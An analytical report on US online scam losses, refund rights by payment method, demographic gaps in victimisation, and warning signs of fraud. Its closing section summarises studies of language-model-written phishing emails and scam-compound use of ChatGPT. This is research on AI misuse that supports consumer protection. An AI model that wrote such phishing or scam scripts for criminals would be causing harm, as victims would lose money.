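With a reporting rate of 7 percent, the same method gives $298 billion. The Consumer Federation of America calls its own choice of rate conservative because some studies found rates as low as 4 or 5 percent, which would mean multiplying by 20 to 25, for a total of $418 billion to $522 billion. The FTC cites one such result, that 4.8 percent of victims of mass-market fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a local organisation that handles complaints about companies.

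Calling the estimate conservative is fair for the reporting rate, but the method also assumes that unreported losses are as large, on average, as reported ones, which is not conservative. The 14 percent is the share of victims who report, not the share of dollars reported. Since people report large losses more often, the share of dollars should be higher, and the multiplier should be smaller.

A slightly longer formula separates the two assumptions:

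total = reported losses × (1 + (1/r − 1) × k)

Here r is the share of victims who report, and k is the average unreported loss divided by the average reported loss. The federation's method sets k at 1. The table shows the total for other values, based on the FBI's $20.877 billion.

| Share of victims who report | Unreported losses equally large (k = 1) | Half as large (k = 0.5) | A quarter as large (k = 0.25) |
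|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $418 billion | $219 billion | $120 billion |
| 7% | $298 billion | $160 billion | $90 billion |
| 14% | $149 billion | $85 billion | $53 billion |
| 20% | $104 billion | $63 billion | $42 billion |

At a reporting rate of 14 percent, halving the size of the unreported losses removes $64 billion from the estimate. Nobody has measured k well. Gallup's survey total of $68 billion is 4.3 times the $15.9 billion reported to the FTC. Only 13 percent of victims had reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement, so the multiple would be 7.7 if unreported losses were as large as reported ones on average. The lower multiple suggests that unreported losses are about half as large, but this is only a rough estimate because the two totals don't cover exactly the same crimes and the survey total is very uncertain.

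The $148 billion also includes more than scams on individuals. The Consumer Federation of America gives a second estimate of $125.6 billion, which counts only what the FBI classes as fraud. That still includes $21.6 billion for business email compromise, even though a survey of individual fraud victims is little guide to how often companies report fraud. Without business email compromise, the estimate is about $104 billion, which is in the upper part of Gallup's interval, while the full $148 billion is above it.

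The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives an average loss of $1,009 per household alongside its $148.2 billion estimate, but the two figures are based on different totals. The $1,009 comes from the state-by-state totals, which add up to only $134.0 billion. Dividing the full estimate by the same number of households gives about $1,116.

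People aged 60 and over reported losing $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024. The FTC estimated that they actually lost between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the assumptions about underreporting. Its upper estimate for adults of all ages was $195.9 billion. The agency says the estimates are uncertain because little is known about underreporting, particularly of large losses, which affect the total most.

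## Who gets the money back, and who loses it

Victims' chances of getting their money back depended heavily on how they had paid. Consumer Reports asked each victim about their most recent scam.

| How the victim paid | Share who recovered money |
|---|---|
| Credit card | 61% |
| Could not recall | 60% |
| Debit card | 45% |
| Check | 43% |
| Bank transfer | 37% |
| Digital wallet | 32% |
| Cash | 32% |
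| Another method | 32% |
| Prepaid or gift card | 19% |
| Peer-to-peer payment service | 15% |
| EBT card (for state food and cash benefits) | 13% |
| Cryptocurrency | 5% |

Only about 800 respondents were victims, and the table divides them into twelve groups, so some groups must be very small. If 40 people paid in cryptocurrency, for example, the 5 percent would be two people. If 200 paid by credit card and 80 by peer-to-peer service, the margins of error would be about 9 and 10 points. The 46-point gap between those two methods is far too wide to be chance, but the order of debit cards, checks and bank transfers could easily change in another sample.

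Consumer Reports found that credit card users recovered money more often than users of most other payment methods, including debit cards and bank transfers, even after controlling for age, income, race and several other traits. But the card may not explain the whole difference. Cash payments can't be reversed, yet 32 percent of people who paid in cash got money back, perhaps from the police or from a seller who gave in, and some credit card users may have recovered money in similar ways.

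The 15 percent figure for peer-to-peer services may also be a little low by comparison, because it could leave out people whose bank repaid them. Aspen Digital's web summary of the report describes the 15 percent as people who got their money back from the service itself.

Gallup's results are harder to reconcile with the table. Victims recovered nothing in 66 percent of the scams in its survey, and the pattern was broadly the same for payment apps as for credit and debit cards. Its groups were also small, probably fewer than 100 people each. Gallup combined credit and debit cards, and some disputes may still have been open when it interviewed people.

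The most important difference is probably what counts as a scam. Gallup left out most card theft. Consumer Reports asked about cyberattacks as well as scams, so its credit card group may include people whose card number a criminal stole and used. Banks have to treat such charges very differently from authorised payments, which victims make themselves after being deceived.

### Who can reverse a payment

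#### Credit card

When someone buys from an online shop by credit card, the bank that issued the card pays the shop's bank through a card network such as Visa, then adds the amount to the cardholder's bill. The cardholder's money doesn't move until they pay that bill, often weeks later. Someone who disputes the charge before then is refusing to pay a debt, which is a much stronger position than asking for money back.

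Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, gives cardholders a right to dispute a "billing error". *Billing error resolution* (2018), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines the term to include charges by someone with no authority to use the card, and charges for goods or services that the customer did not accept or that did not arrive as agreed. Credit cards are unusual in offering the second protection, which covers people who made the payment themselves.

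The rule covers problems such as late delivery, the wrong quantity, or goods different from those agreed, according to *Credit and Debit Card Issuers’ Obligations when Consumers Dispute Transactions with Merchants* in the Federal Reserve publication Consumer Compliance Outlook. It does not cover complaints about the quality of goods that the buyer accepted. A customer who ordered a leather jacket and received a plastic ring has a good case, but one who received a flimsy jacket and kept it may not.

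The procedure has several steps:

1. The cardholder writes to the bank. OCC's *What do I do if I dispute a charge*, guidance from the federal regulator of national banks, states that the letter must identify the account and give the reason for the dispute and the type, date and amount of the error. It must arrive within 60 days after the bank sent the first statement showing the charge.
2. The bank acknowledges the letter within 30 days, unless it has already settled the matter.
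3. The bank investigates and decides within two billing cycles, or 90 days at most. Quavo's *Regulation Z, Plainly Explained*, a guide from a company that sells dispute software to banks, adds that the cardholder can withhold the disputed amount in the meantime. The bank can't collect it or report it as overdue.
4. If the bank finds an error, it removes the charge. It can then try to reclaim the money from the shop's bank under the card network's rules. This reversal is a chargeback.

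Cardholders do not have to contact the shop first, which helps when the shop is fake and nobody answers. As of August 2026, the text published by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, still included this rule.

Even so, 39 percent of victims who paid by credit card recovered nothing. Some probably never asked, or asked too late. Others may have fallen for a scam the rule doesn't cover. If a caller persuades a man to buy $500 of gift cards at a supermarket and read out the numbers, the man will struggle to dispute the charge because the supermarket delivered what it sold.

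#### Debit card

A debit card payment comes straight out of the customer's bank account. If it was fraudulent, the customer is short of money while the bank investigates.

A different law applies here, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, along with its implementing rule, Regulation E. The Act protects people against unauthorised transfers, which the CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* defines as transfers started by someone other than the customer, without actual authority and with no benefit to the customer.

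Once a customer reports such a transfer, the bank must investigate promptly, without waiting for the customer to send more information. If it finds an error, it must correct it within one business day. A customer who was negligent, for example by writing their PIN on the card, has the same protection as anyone else. If the bank credited the account during the investigation and then finds no error, it can take that money back only after explaining its finding in writing, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Error Resolution and Liability Limitations Under Regulations E and Z*.

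The CFPB's list of errors under the Act includes unauthorised transfers, transfers of the wrong amount and bookkeeping mistakes, but not goods that never arrived. Someone who pays a fake shop by debit card starts the payment and agrees to the amount, so the Act gives them no right to a refund.

They may still get one through the card network. Utah's Credit Unions' *Card Disputes Outline* (2023) compares the two federal rules with Visa's dispute rules, which cover purchases with any Visa-branded card. A bank may therefore be able to charge back a debit card purchase as well, but under the network's rules instead of federal law. This may be why the recovery rate for debit cards is closer to that for credit cards than to that for peer-to-peer services.

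#### Peer-to-peer payment

Zelle moves money directly from one bank account to another, usually within minutes. Venmo and Cash App can also hold a balance for their users. In either case, the criminal can withdraw the money or transfer it elsewhere before the victim notices the scam. The sender's bank can ask the receiving company to return the money, but it is often already gone.

The Electronic Fund Transfer Act covers these payments too, and the outcome depends on who started the transfer. Suppose a caller claims to work in the fraud department of a man's bank and asks him for the code he has just been texted. She uses it to get into his account and sends herself $900. The CFPB treats this as an unauthorised transfer, even though he gave her the code, because she obtained it by fraud.

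If she instead tells him much the same lie to persuade him to send the $900 himself, to what she calls a safe account, he loses the same amount. But the transfer no longer fits the definition, so the bank has no duty under the Act to refund it.

A company that holds customers' accounts, whether it is a bank or a payment app, must investigate unauthorised transfers. Aspen Digital was therefore too broad when it wrote in 2025 that the law does not require payment apps such as Cash App and Venmo to have fraud protection and investigation policies. Its statement is closer to the truth for authorised payments, which victims send themselves. In Gallup's survey, victims personally sent the money in 49 percent of scams, most often through a payment app.

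Some countries make banks reimburse customers for many payments they authorised. In the United States, reimbursement still depended on who started the transfer as of June 2026, according to CFPB guidance mostly last updated in 2021. An app or bank may choose to refund a customer anyway, but people seem to find the apps less helpful than banks. Of those who reported a scam to a payment app or website, 19 percent were satisfied with the outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who reported it to a bank.

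#### Cryptocurrency

A cryptocurrency payment doesn't go through a bank that could reverse it. The sender approves the transfer with a private key, a secret code that controls the coins. A network of computers then records the transfer on a shared ledger. After that, only someone with the recipient's key can move the coins.

Most people buy coins through an exchange, a company that trades and stores them. An exchange can freeze coins in accounts it controls, but it can't retrieve coins that have already gone elsewhere. A law that made exchanges refund victims would not reverse the payment, so the exchange would have to use its own money.

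Disputing the original purchase of the coins is unlikely to work either, because if the victim bought them by card from a genuine exchange, the exchange delivered what it sold. The few victims who recover something probably do so because the police or an exchange found the coins before the criminal cashed them in.

### One $235 purchase, paid for in two ways

A woman sees an advertisement for a garden bench at $235, the median loss in the survey. She orders it on 1 April from a fake shop that promises delivery by the end of the month.

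Suppose she pays by credit card. On 20 April, her bank sends the statement that shows the charge, which gives her until 19 June to dispute it. The bench hasn't come by 5 May, so she sends the bank a dispute letter that arrives the same day. The bank must acknowledge the letter by 4 June and decide by 3 August at the latest. She leaves the $235 out of her next payment. The shop can't show that it delivered anything, so the bank removes the charge. If she had believed the shop's emails about customs delays until July, she would have missed the deadline.

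Suppose the shop asks her to pay through Zelle instead. She enters $235 and confirms, and the criminal moves the money elsewhere that evening. When she calls her bank on 5 May, it finds that she started the transfer and that the right amount went to the account she had entered. The bank may ask for the money back on her behalf or refund her as a gesture of goodwill. If it does neither, she loses the $235.

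If the fake shop had also tricked her into giving up her banking password, and the criminal had used it to send himself a second $235, she could reclaim the second payment under the Act but not the first.

A refund doesn't always undo the harm. In Gallup's survey, 38 percent of people whose households got all their money back still described the scam as a moderate or severe financial hardship. One woman waited only three days for her refund, but she was living from pay cheque to pay cheque and told the interviewer that "three days can mean a tank of gas to get to work".

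### Who recovers money

Fifty-three percent of victims aged 60 and over got their money back, compared with 39 percent or fewer in each younger group. This may be because older people use credit cards or checks more often, or have more time to pursue a claim, but these are guesses. The type of scam could matter as much as the type of payment.

The 53 percent is a share of people, not of dollars, so someone who recovered $80 counts the same as someone who recovered $80,000. Very large losses make up most of the money that older Americans tell the FTC they have lost, so the share of dollars recovered could be much lower.

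Forty-six percent of Hispanic victims, 45 percent of white victims and 29 percent of Black victims recovered money. After Consumer Reports controlled for other traits, the gap between Hispanic and Black victims was statistically significant, but the gap between white and Black victims was not, although it is only one percentage point smaller.

This can happen when groups differ in other ways. For example, white Americans are older on average than Black Americans, and older victims recover money more often, so age may explain part of the gap. Each group is so small that a real difference of several points could easily go undetected, so the result does not show that white and Black victims are equally likely to recover their money. The analysis also did not control for payment method.

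### Social media use as a risk factor

Consumer Reports presents both payment methods and social media use as risk factors in the 2026 edition. In the announcement, Higginbotham wrote that social media use "can increase your risk" of falling for a scam. That is a causal claim, but a one-time survey can show at most that people who use social media are more likely to have lost money.

Social media could cause losses in several ways. Aspen Digital reported that in the 2025 survey, 64 percent of social media users had received friend requests from strangers in the past year, and 21 percent had bought something by clicking on an advertisement. One woman told Gallup that she had assumed Facebook vetted the sponsored advertisement that deceived her. Another sent $60 after a request from a friend's account, which a criminal had taken over. The friend had asked her for money before, so the request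 didn't seem strange.

But people who use social media a lot may also shop online more, or be more willing to deal with strangers. Controls for age and income would not remove those differences. Timing is also a problem, because the survey asked about losses at any time in the past. Someone who uses Instagram every day in 2026 may have lost money to a phone scam in 2009, before Instagram existed.

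Data on where losses begin avoid some of these problems, but the figures vary widely. About 30 percent of Americans who lost money to scams in 2025 said the scam started on social media, according to Dataconomy (2026). In Gallup's survey, 12 percent of scams began when the victim saw a post on social media. Gallup counted direct messages separately, along with website purchases (17 percent), some of which may have started with a social media advertisement.

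Consumer Reports found that 10 percent of people's latest scam attempts began on social media. If the share of losses is 30 percent, an attempt there is nearly four times as likely to succeed as one elsewhere:

(30 / 10) / (70 / 90) ≈ 3.9

Using Gallup's 12 percent gives only about 1.2. Both calculations are rough, because they combine surveys with different definitions and because the latest scam attempt a person received may not be typical of the rest.

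Even the higher figure would not show how much safer people would be if they left social media, because criminals could still reach them by email or phone. An experiment could give a better answer. For instance, a platform could remove suspected scam advertisements for a random half of its users, and researchers could ask both halves about their losses from any kind of scam.

### Gaps by race and income

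In 2025, 37 percent of Black Americans who had encountered a scam attempt said they had lost money, compared with 15 percent of white Americans. The share also fell steadily as household income rose:

| Household income | Lost money, among those who had encountered an attempt, 2025 |
|---|---|
| Less than $30,000 | 29% |
| $30,000 to $59,999 | 24% |
| $60,000 to $99,999 | 19% |
| $100,000 or more | 10% |

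Consumer Reports said this was the first time it had found an income gap. The racial gap had also appeared in 2024. In 2025, both gaps were statistically significant after controlling for factors including race and income, so neither fully explains the other.

News coverage has sometimes left out which group these percentages describe. Axios' *Online scammers duping 20% of the U.S. adults they encounter* (2024) reported that one-third of Black respondents, 30 percent of Hispanic respondents and 13 percent of white respondents had lost money. These are shares of the 46 percent who answered yes to the general question about encountering a scam. They can't be shares of everyone surveyed, because only about one in ten adults had lost money.

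This base could distort the comparison, because many people who had encountered scams answered no. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 100 who lost money. If 600 people in one group and 300 in the other say they have encountered an attempt, the loss rates among those who said yes would be 17 and 33 percent, even though 10 percent of each group lost money. If Black or low-income respondents were less likely to call an everyday spam message a scam, that could explain some of the 2025 gap.

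Gallup's survey is a useful check because it asked about losses without first asking whether people had encountered a scam. It too found higher rates of loss among people of colour and adults with lower incomes, as well as among those without a bachelor's degree. These groups probably do lose money more often, but the size of the gaps is more doubtful. Gallup described the rate for households at or below the median income as only slightly higher. It also found that demographic traits were generally a poor guide to who became a victim, and that rates were similar across age groups.

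A loss also does more damage to a household with little to spare. Fifty-eight percent of victimised households earning less than $80,000 a year described the scam as a moderate or severe hardship.

### Whether payment methods explain the gaps

Aspen Digital suggested that payment methods help explain the racial gap. It cited a 2021 FTC report in which people living in communities of colour more often reported paying scammers by debit card, cash, cryptocurrency or money order, while reports from white Americans more often involved credit cards. If Black victims use methods that make refunds harder, more of them will be left with a loss.

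The 2026 recovery rates make it possible to test this roughly. Assume that scammers trick equal shares of Black and white Americans into paying, and that people who got a refund answered no when Consumer Reports asked in 2025 whether they had ever lost money. The gap would then depend only on recovery. With 29 percent of Black victims and 45 percent of white victims recovering their money, 71 and 55 percent would still have a loss to report:

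0.71 / 0.55 ≈ 1.3

The ratio in the 2025 survey was much larger:

37 / 15 ≈ 2.5

Recovery could therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. Even if every white victim had paid by credit card and every Black victim by peer-to-peer service, the ratio would be only about 2.2 (0.85 / 0.39). The observed ratio is uncertain because the 2025 survey probably included little more than 100 Black respondents who had encountered a scam attempt. The true ratio could be as low as about 1.7, which is still above 1.3.

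The income gap is even larger, with people in the lowest income group 2.9 times as likely to report a loss as those in the highest. Even if everyone in the lowest group had paid in cryptocurrency and everyone in the highest by credit card, differences in recovery between those payment methods would produce a ratio of only about 2.4.

These calculations are generous to the explanation. If people with refunds answered yes in 2025, recovery had no effect on the gaps at all.

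Payment habits could also affect whether a scam succeeds. A shop that accepts only Zelle may seem odd to someone who normally pays by credit card, but not to someone who uses Zelle for everything. The recovery rates can't show whether this happens.

The kinds of scam that reach people may matter too. The FTC found that student loan forgiveness scams, false business opportunities and pyramid schemes disproportionately affected Black or Latino communities. Such offers appeal most to people who have debts or need extra income, which could also help explain the income gap. To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare Black and white victims, or richer and poorer ones, who encountered the same type of scam and paid the same way.

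## How people recognise a scam, and what personal details change

Most scam attempts fail before any money moves. A spam filter catches the message, or the recipient deletes it. Some people reply but withdraw when payment comes up, and occasionally a bank clerk or relative stops someone who was about to pay. The 74 percent of adults who had encountered a scam without losing money include both those who ignored a text and those who backed out just before paying. Higginbotham noted in announcing the 2026 report that it also covers which features of an attempt made people suspicious and led them to withdraw.

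Some warning signs, such as a misspelled word, come from the scammer's carelessness, and a more careful scammer can remove them. Others, such as an unusual request for a payment that nobody can reverse, come from something the scam needs to succeed. A scammer who stops asking for such payments removes the warning sign but also loses a good part of the income.

### Why the warning signs work

An odd payment request is probably the most reliable sign of a scam, because scammers need payments that are hard to reverse. Suppose a scammer tricks ten people into paying $500 each by credit card and another ten into paying $500 each in cryptocurrency. At the recovery rates in the 2026 survey (61 percent for credit cards and 5 percent for cryptocurrency), and if he had to fund every refund himself, he would keep about $1,950 from the first group and $4,750 from the second. That gives him a strong reason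 to insist on cryptocurrency or gift cards, which a real tax office has no reason to want.

The requested payment method is a late warning sign, often appearing after the victim already believes the story. It also doesn't help when the method is normal for the situation. Many people pay babysitters with Zelle, and a fake shop may accept credit cards because shoppers would leave if it didn't.

Scammers create urgency to get the payment before the victim calls the bank's published number or talks to a sensible friend, since most scams would fail if either happened. Demands for secrecy have the same purpose. Honest organisations set deadlines too, but a genuine fraud department loses nothing if the customer hangs up and calls back ten minutes later. A caller who tries hard to prevent that is therefore a stronger sign of a scam than the deadline itself. Romance and investment scams are the main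 exception, since the scammer may spend months building trust and apply pressure only near the end.

Unexpected contact is harder to interpret. Scammers usually have to make contact first, because people don't seek out fake bank employees. Real banks also call without warning, though, so an unexpected call is a reason to check but proves little by itself.

Scammers can also weaken this sign by choosing a common pretext. Package deliveries and banking, the most common subjects in the AP-NORC poll, both work well for this. If a scammer texts a million people about a delivery problem and one in five is waiting for a parcel, the message will seem timely to 200,000 of them, even if the scammer doesn't know which ones. The sign disappears when the victim initiates the contact, for example by clicking on an advertisement for a fake shop.

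Scammers use mismatched addresses partly out of carelessness and partly because they have to. A scammer who wants someone to type a password into a copy of a bank's website has to put the copy at an address he controls, because he can't use the bank's own address without breaking into its systems. But he can make the difference hard to see by putting the bank's name near the start of the web address, where most people look. The part that identifies the site's owner is further right, just before the first single slash. Phones often show only a sender's display name, which the sender chooses, and criminals can fake the number on caller ID.

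Scammers can also leave out the link. In McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), a survey of 7,500 consumers, 26 percent said that suspicious social messages now contained no link. That figure is a share of people, not messages, and McAfee sells security software, so it isn't a good measure of how common such messages are. But the tactic makes sense, because a message that only says hello gives the recipient no link to inspect. By the time a link or an account number arrives, the recipient may have been chatting with the scammer for a week.

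Of the signs people use to recognise a scam, clumsy language depends most on the scammer being careless. A scammer can avoid it by writing one good message and sending it to everyone. Some scammers may have left mistakes in on purpose, because an implausible message puts off sceptical people who would have wasted the scammer's time. Good grammar was never proof that a message was genuine, and it is even weaker evidence now that language models can write fluent text for almost nothing.

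McAfee concludes that strange links, odd grammar and bizarre requests are no longer enough to identify a scam. That seems right about grammar and half right about links. It is less convincing about requests, because a scammer can word a demand for gift cards better but still has to ask for something of value.

Checking also takes time. McAfee's respondents put the number of scam messages at 14 a day, at a cost of 114 hours a year, which works out at about 80 seconds per message:

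114 × 3,600 / (14 × 365) ≈ 80

These are rough estimates from people's own accounts, but they help explain why most people rely on quick signs, since phoning their bank 14 times a day would be impractical.

### Most people think they can spot fraud

People can know the signs of fraud and still not react to them in an appealing offer. In *Confident you can detect financial fraud?*, Fontes, Valdes and colleagues (2026) compared people's confidence that they could recognise fraud with their responses to a suspicious investment. The FINRA Investor Education Foundation, linked to the body that oversees US brokerage firms, paid for the study and published it in March 2026. The data came from 1,004 adults on a probability panel, interviewed in English between 5 and 8 September 2025, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

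The first question described an investment that promised a guaranteed, risk-free return of 25 percent a year for five years. At that rate, money roughly triples:

1.25⁵ ≈ 3.05

An investor who put in $10,000 would have about $30,500 at the end. No legitimate investment can promise that return without risk, yet 63 percent of respondents said they would definitely (21 percent) or probably (42 percent) invest.

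The survey didn't mention fraud until after this question. It later asked how confident people were that they could identify a financial fraud or scam before it cost them money, and 71 percent chose one of the top two points on a five-point scale. This order strengthens the design, because real scammers don't mention fraud before making an offer.

The two percentages add up to more than 100, so at least 34 percent of adults (71 + 63 − 100) were both confident and willing to invest. If confidence were unrelated to willingness to invest, the share would be about 45 percent. Among people earning over $100,000, 79 percent were confident and 74 percent would invest, so at least 53 percent were both.

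The question does not establish that these people would fall for a real scam, although Fontes and colleagues write that nearly two-thirds of respondents would likely lose money to such a scheme. Some respondents may have taken the guarantee as a given in the question, and investing would be sensible if the guarantee were real. Respondents also had no company to look up and no money at stake.

The results by income are another reason for caution. People earning over $100,000 were more willing to invest than those earning under $50,000 (74 percent compared with 58), but they were less likely to have lost money to fraud in the past year (10 percent compared with 19). If the question measured how easily people fall for fraud in general, the higher earners should have been more likely to lose money. Perhaps some people with low incomes said no because they had nothing to invest, rather than because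 they saw a warning sign.

The confidence question also covered all kinds of financial fraud, although the study's summary describes the 71 percent as confident about investment fraud specifically. Someone who deletes fake parcel texts every day has some reason to feel confident, even if they know little about investments. So the study is good evidence that many people don't react to an impossible promise, but weaker evidence of how many would hand over their savings.

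This confidence doesn't seem to come from thinking fraud is rare. Respondents guessed that 46 percent of adults lose money to it each year, about three times the 14 percent who said it had happened to them. Half worried about a relative or close friend losing money, but only 29 percent worried about losing it themselves.

A scam can be hard to recognise even after the victim has paid. Of the 14 percent of adults who reported losing money to fraud, half said they "definitely" had and half said "probably", so many were still unsure what had happened to them. The "definitely" group, at 7 percent of adults, is close to Gallup's 6 percent for losses in 2025.

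People who had lost money were much less confident than others (42 percent compared with 76). The simpler explanation is that being cheated damages confidence, but the gap could also mean that caution about one's own judgement offers no protection. Similarly, people who kept up with news about fraud had lost money about as often as those who didn't (15 and 12 percent), but Fontes and colleagues point out that many people probably start reading about fraud only after it happens to them, which could hide any benefit.

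### When the scammer knows something about the target

Personal details make all of this harder. Twenty percent of people who had encountered any scam attempt said the latest one used their details, and the share was 32 percent where that attempt began with a phone call, according to Consumer Reports. Since 11 percent of latest attempts began by phone, the rate for all the others must have been about 19 percent:

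(0.20 − 0.11 × 0.32) / 0.89 ≈ 0.19

The phone group probably had about 470 respondents, which gives a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, so the difference is too large to be chance. One likely reason is that a scammer can send a million identical emails for very little money, but each call takes up someone's time, so it makes sense to call people the scammer already knows something about. A caller also has more chances to mention a personal detail, and the person who answers may remember it better than a line in an email.

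These percentages depend on what people noticed. Consumer Reports describes the phone attempts as "somehow personalized", which could include callers who knew only a first name as well as those who knew a bank balance. A parcel text may have seemed personal only because it happened to arrive when someone was expecting a delivery. But people can't report personalised scams that they still believe were genuine, and those may be the most convincing ones.

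Details work because people treat private knowledge as proof of identity. Banks have taught them to do so by asking customers for a date of birth or the last digits of an account number. Suppose half of all calls that claim to come from a bank are fake, and every genuine caller knows the last four digits of the customer's card. If only 1 percent of fake callers know them too, a customer who hears the right digits can be almost sure the call is real, since the chance that it is fake drops from 50 percent to about 1:

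0.01 / (0.01 + 1) ≈ 0.01

If a leak means that 60 percent of fake callers know the digits, the chance is still 38 percent:

0.6 / (0.6 + 1) ≈ 0.38

The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens with any detail criminals can buy. The customer hears the same words in both cases and can't tell from the call which case applies.

### Where the details come from

Many details come from data breaches, in which criminals copy a company's customer records and use or sell them. A single breach may reveal little, but criminals can combine several. If one file contains names, email addresses and phone numbers, and another contains email addresses and recent purchases, a criminal can match the email addresses and call people about something they bought.

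Scammers get some personal information from the victims themselves. About a quarter of adults told AP-NORC that a scammer had tricked them into giving it up, and those details can make the next attempt more convincing. Companies also sell customer data legally. People who get a scam call can rarely tell which of these sources the scammer used.

#### Account takeovers

About three in ten Americans have had an account taken over. These takeovers give scammers details that no customer database contains. Consumer Reports says they are often a precursor to a scam or a way to scam others.

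A criminal can get into an account by tricking its owner into giving up the password or by trying passwords leaked in an old breach. The second method works because many people reuse passwords. In a Consumer Reports survey (2025), 34 percent of adults said they did not use a unique password for each account.

Suppose a criminal gets into a woman's email account this way. He searches it for invoices and finds one from her roofer, showing how much she owes for a repair. He then poses as the roofer and emails her from an address similar to the real one, giving the correct amount but new bank details. She is expecting a bill, so the message doesn't need to sound urgent, and it may be well written. The remaining signs of a scam are the slightly wrong address and the change of bank account. If he had broken into the roofer's account instead, the address would also be correct.

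A scammer who takes over a social media account gets a list of the owner's friends and a record of how the owner talks to them. Consumer Reports asked about account takeovers involving impersonation, including those of social media, email and video game profiles. Social media takeovers were the most common, and 14 percent of Americans had experienced one.

The harm can spread well beyond the 14 percent. If takeovers were spread evenly, someone with only ten friends on social media would have about a 78 percent chance that at least one of them had been through this:

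1 − 0.86¹⁰ ≈ 0.78

Yet only 36 percent of adults said a scammer had ever posed as someone they know, and that includes scammers who hadn't taken over an account, such as a stranger who texts "Hi Mum" from a new number. Perhaps criminals who take over an account write to only some of the owner's friends, or takeovers are concentrated in certain groups of friends. The wording may matter too, because the survey item gave text, email and voicemail as examples but not social media. Some people may also never have found out that a scammer was posing as their friend.

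### Confidence that personal data stays private

Americans have become much less confident that their personal data, including health and financial records, stays private and isn't shared without their knowledge. Consumer Reports has asked about this every year since 2022.

| Answer | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very confident | 7% | 10% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
| Somewhat confident | 45% | 46% | 45% | 40% | 27% |
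| Not too confident | 34% | 31% | 32% | 36% | 39% |
| Not confident at all | 14% | 13% | 15% | 16% | 29% |

The share who were very or somewhat confident fell from 48 percent in 2025 to 32 percent in 2026 (the rounded figures in the table add up to 33). It had already dropped 8 points over the previous two years. The latest fall is far too large to be due to chance, and nearly all of it was in the share who answered "somewhat confident".

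Part of the fall may come from earlier questions in the survey. In May 2026, everyone reached this question after a set about companies that sell customer data. They had read in its introduction that many companies sell sensitive information, including health information, and 90 percent then said they would support a law against it. Reading this may well have made people less confident that nobody is distributing their own health history. The published results for May 2025 contain no similar set of questions, although one answer option on another subject mentioned the sale of financial data. Because no group skipped the 2026 questions on data sales, their effect can't be measured.

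Even if the whole fall is genuine, criminals did not necessarily obtain the data of another 16 percent of Americans in a year. A person can lose confidence because of a news story, or stay confident because a letter about a breach went to an old address. Exposure also builds up over time. Criminals who obtained a Social Security number in a 2017 leak still have it in 2026, and its owner probably hasn't changed it. Many of the 56 percent who felt confident in 2023 may therefore have already been wrong.

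The question also covers legal sales of data, which people may dislike for reasons unrelated to scams.

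## Whether AI makes scams harder to spot

CBS News blamed AI for a surge in digital fraud when it covered the Consumer Reports survey. AI could help scammers by making each attempt more convincing, or by making attempts cheaper so that criminals can send more of them. Only the first makes an individual scam harder to spot. Researchers have tested for this effect by giving people emails, voices or pictures, some made by AI and some not, and comparing how they respond.

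### What AI changes at each stage

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write text and hold conversations. Other AI systems produce speech, pictures or video. Each kind makes some signs of a scam less reliable but leaves others intact.

| What AI does for a scammer | Sign that weakens | Signs that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Writes fluent text in any language | Clumsy grammar and spelling | The sender's real address, the request for money or a password |
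| Collects public information about a target | A generic greeting, an irrelevant story | Wrong or outdated details, a sudden change of bank account |
| Keeps up a conversation for weeks | Slow, scripted or inconsistent replies | Excuses for never meeting, investment tips from a stranger |
| Imitates a voice | A voice that sounds wrong | Secrecy, an odd payment method, a story that collapses after one call to the real person |
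| Produces images and video | No photograph, or one stolen from elsewhere | An endorsement that appears nowhere on the person's own website |
| Builds a shop site | Broken layout, poor product photographs | The web address, the payment methods on offer, a shop nobody has heard of |

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan et al., 2025) reports on interviews with 145 insiders from scam compounds, the guarded sites in Southeast Asia where criminal groups force trafficked people to run online scams. Most of the insiders were trafficking survivors. All 34 people interviewed from late 2024 onwards said ChatGPT was part of their daily work. They used it to polish their writing, translate into languages such as Arabic and Spanish, and draft replies based on the chat so far. Senior staff still took over when it was time to get the victim to invest, because the bosses considered that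 step too important to automate.

The request for payment is also the most noticeable sign of the best-known kind of voice scam. *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026), a cover story from AARP, the advocacy group for Americans aged 50 and over, describes how Sharon Brightwell, a retired music teacher in Florida, answered a call in July 2025 and heard what sounded like her daughter sobbing that she had been in an accident. A man who said he was a police officer then told Brightwell to put $15,000 in cash in a cardboard box and give it to a courier, and she did. When the callers demanded another $30,000, her grandson checked a locator app and saw that his mother was at work.

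Brightwell had no doubt about the voice, and believes the criminals cloned it from a Facebook post. That is plausible, but a sobbing actor might also have convinced her, since scammers tricked grandparents this way long before voice cloning. Either way, nothing in the voice made her suspicious. The request for a box of cash could have, because courts don't send couriers to collect bail.

Researchers have studied fake shops less. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) notes that much of the earlier work on AI and targeted phishing covered only the messages, not the websites behind them. This gap is significant because many people have ordered something online that never arrived.

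### AI-written phishing emails

In an early test led by Harvard researcher Fred Heiding, AI-written phishing emails drew more clicks than generic ones but far fewer than emails designed by hand using expert rules. Heiding, Schneier and colleagues (2023), in *Devising and Detecting Phishing*, sent emails to 112 people and recorded who clicked on the link. The click rate was 19 to 28 percent for generic phishing emails, 30 to 44 percent for emails written by the language model GPT-4, and 69 to 79 percent for the hand-designed emails.

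A year later, the gap between AI and human experts had closed. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues recruited 101 people around universities and randomly assigned them to four groups. The click rate was 12 percent for ordinary phishing emails, 54 percent for emails by human experts, 54 percent for emails AI researched and wrote alone, and 56 percent for AI emails with some human help.

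The improvement is less clear than it looks. AI rose from 30–44 percent to 54, but the experts also fell from 69–79 percent to 54, which suggests that the emails or the participants were different. The groups were also small. With about 25 people in each, the margin of error for the difference between the experts and AI is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.54 × 0.46 / 25) ≈ 0.28

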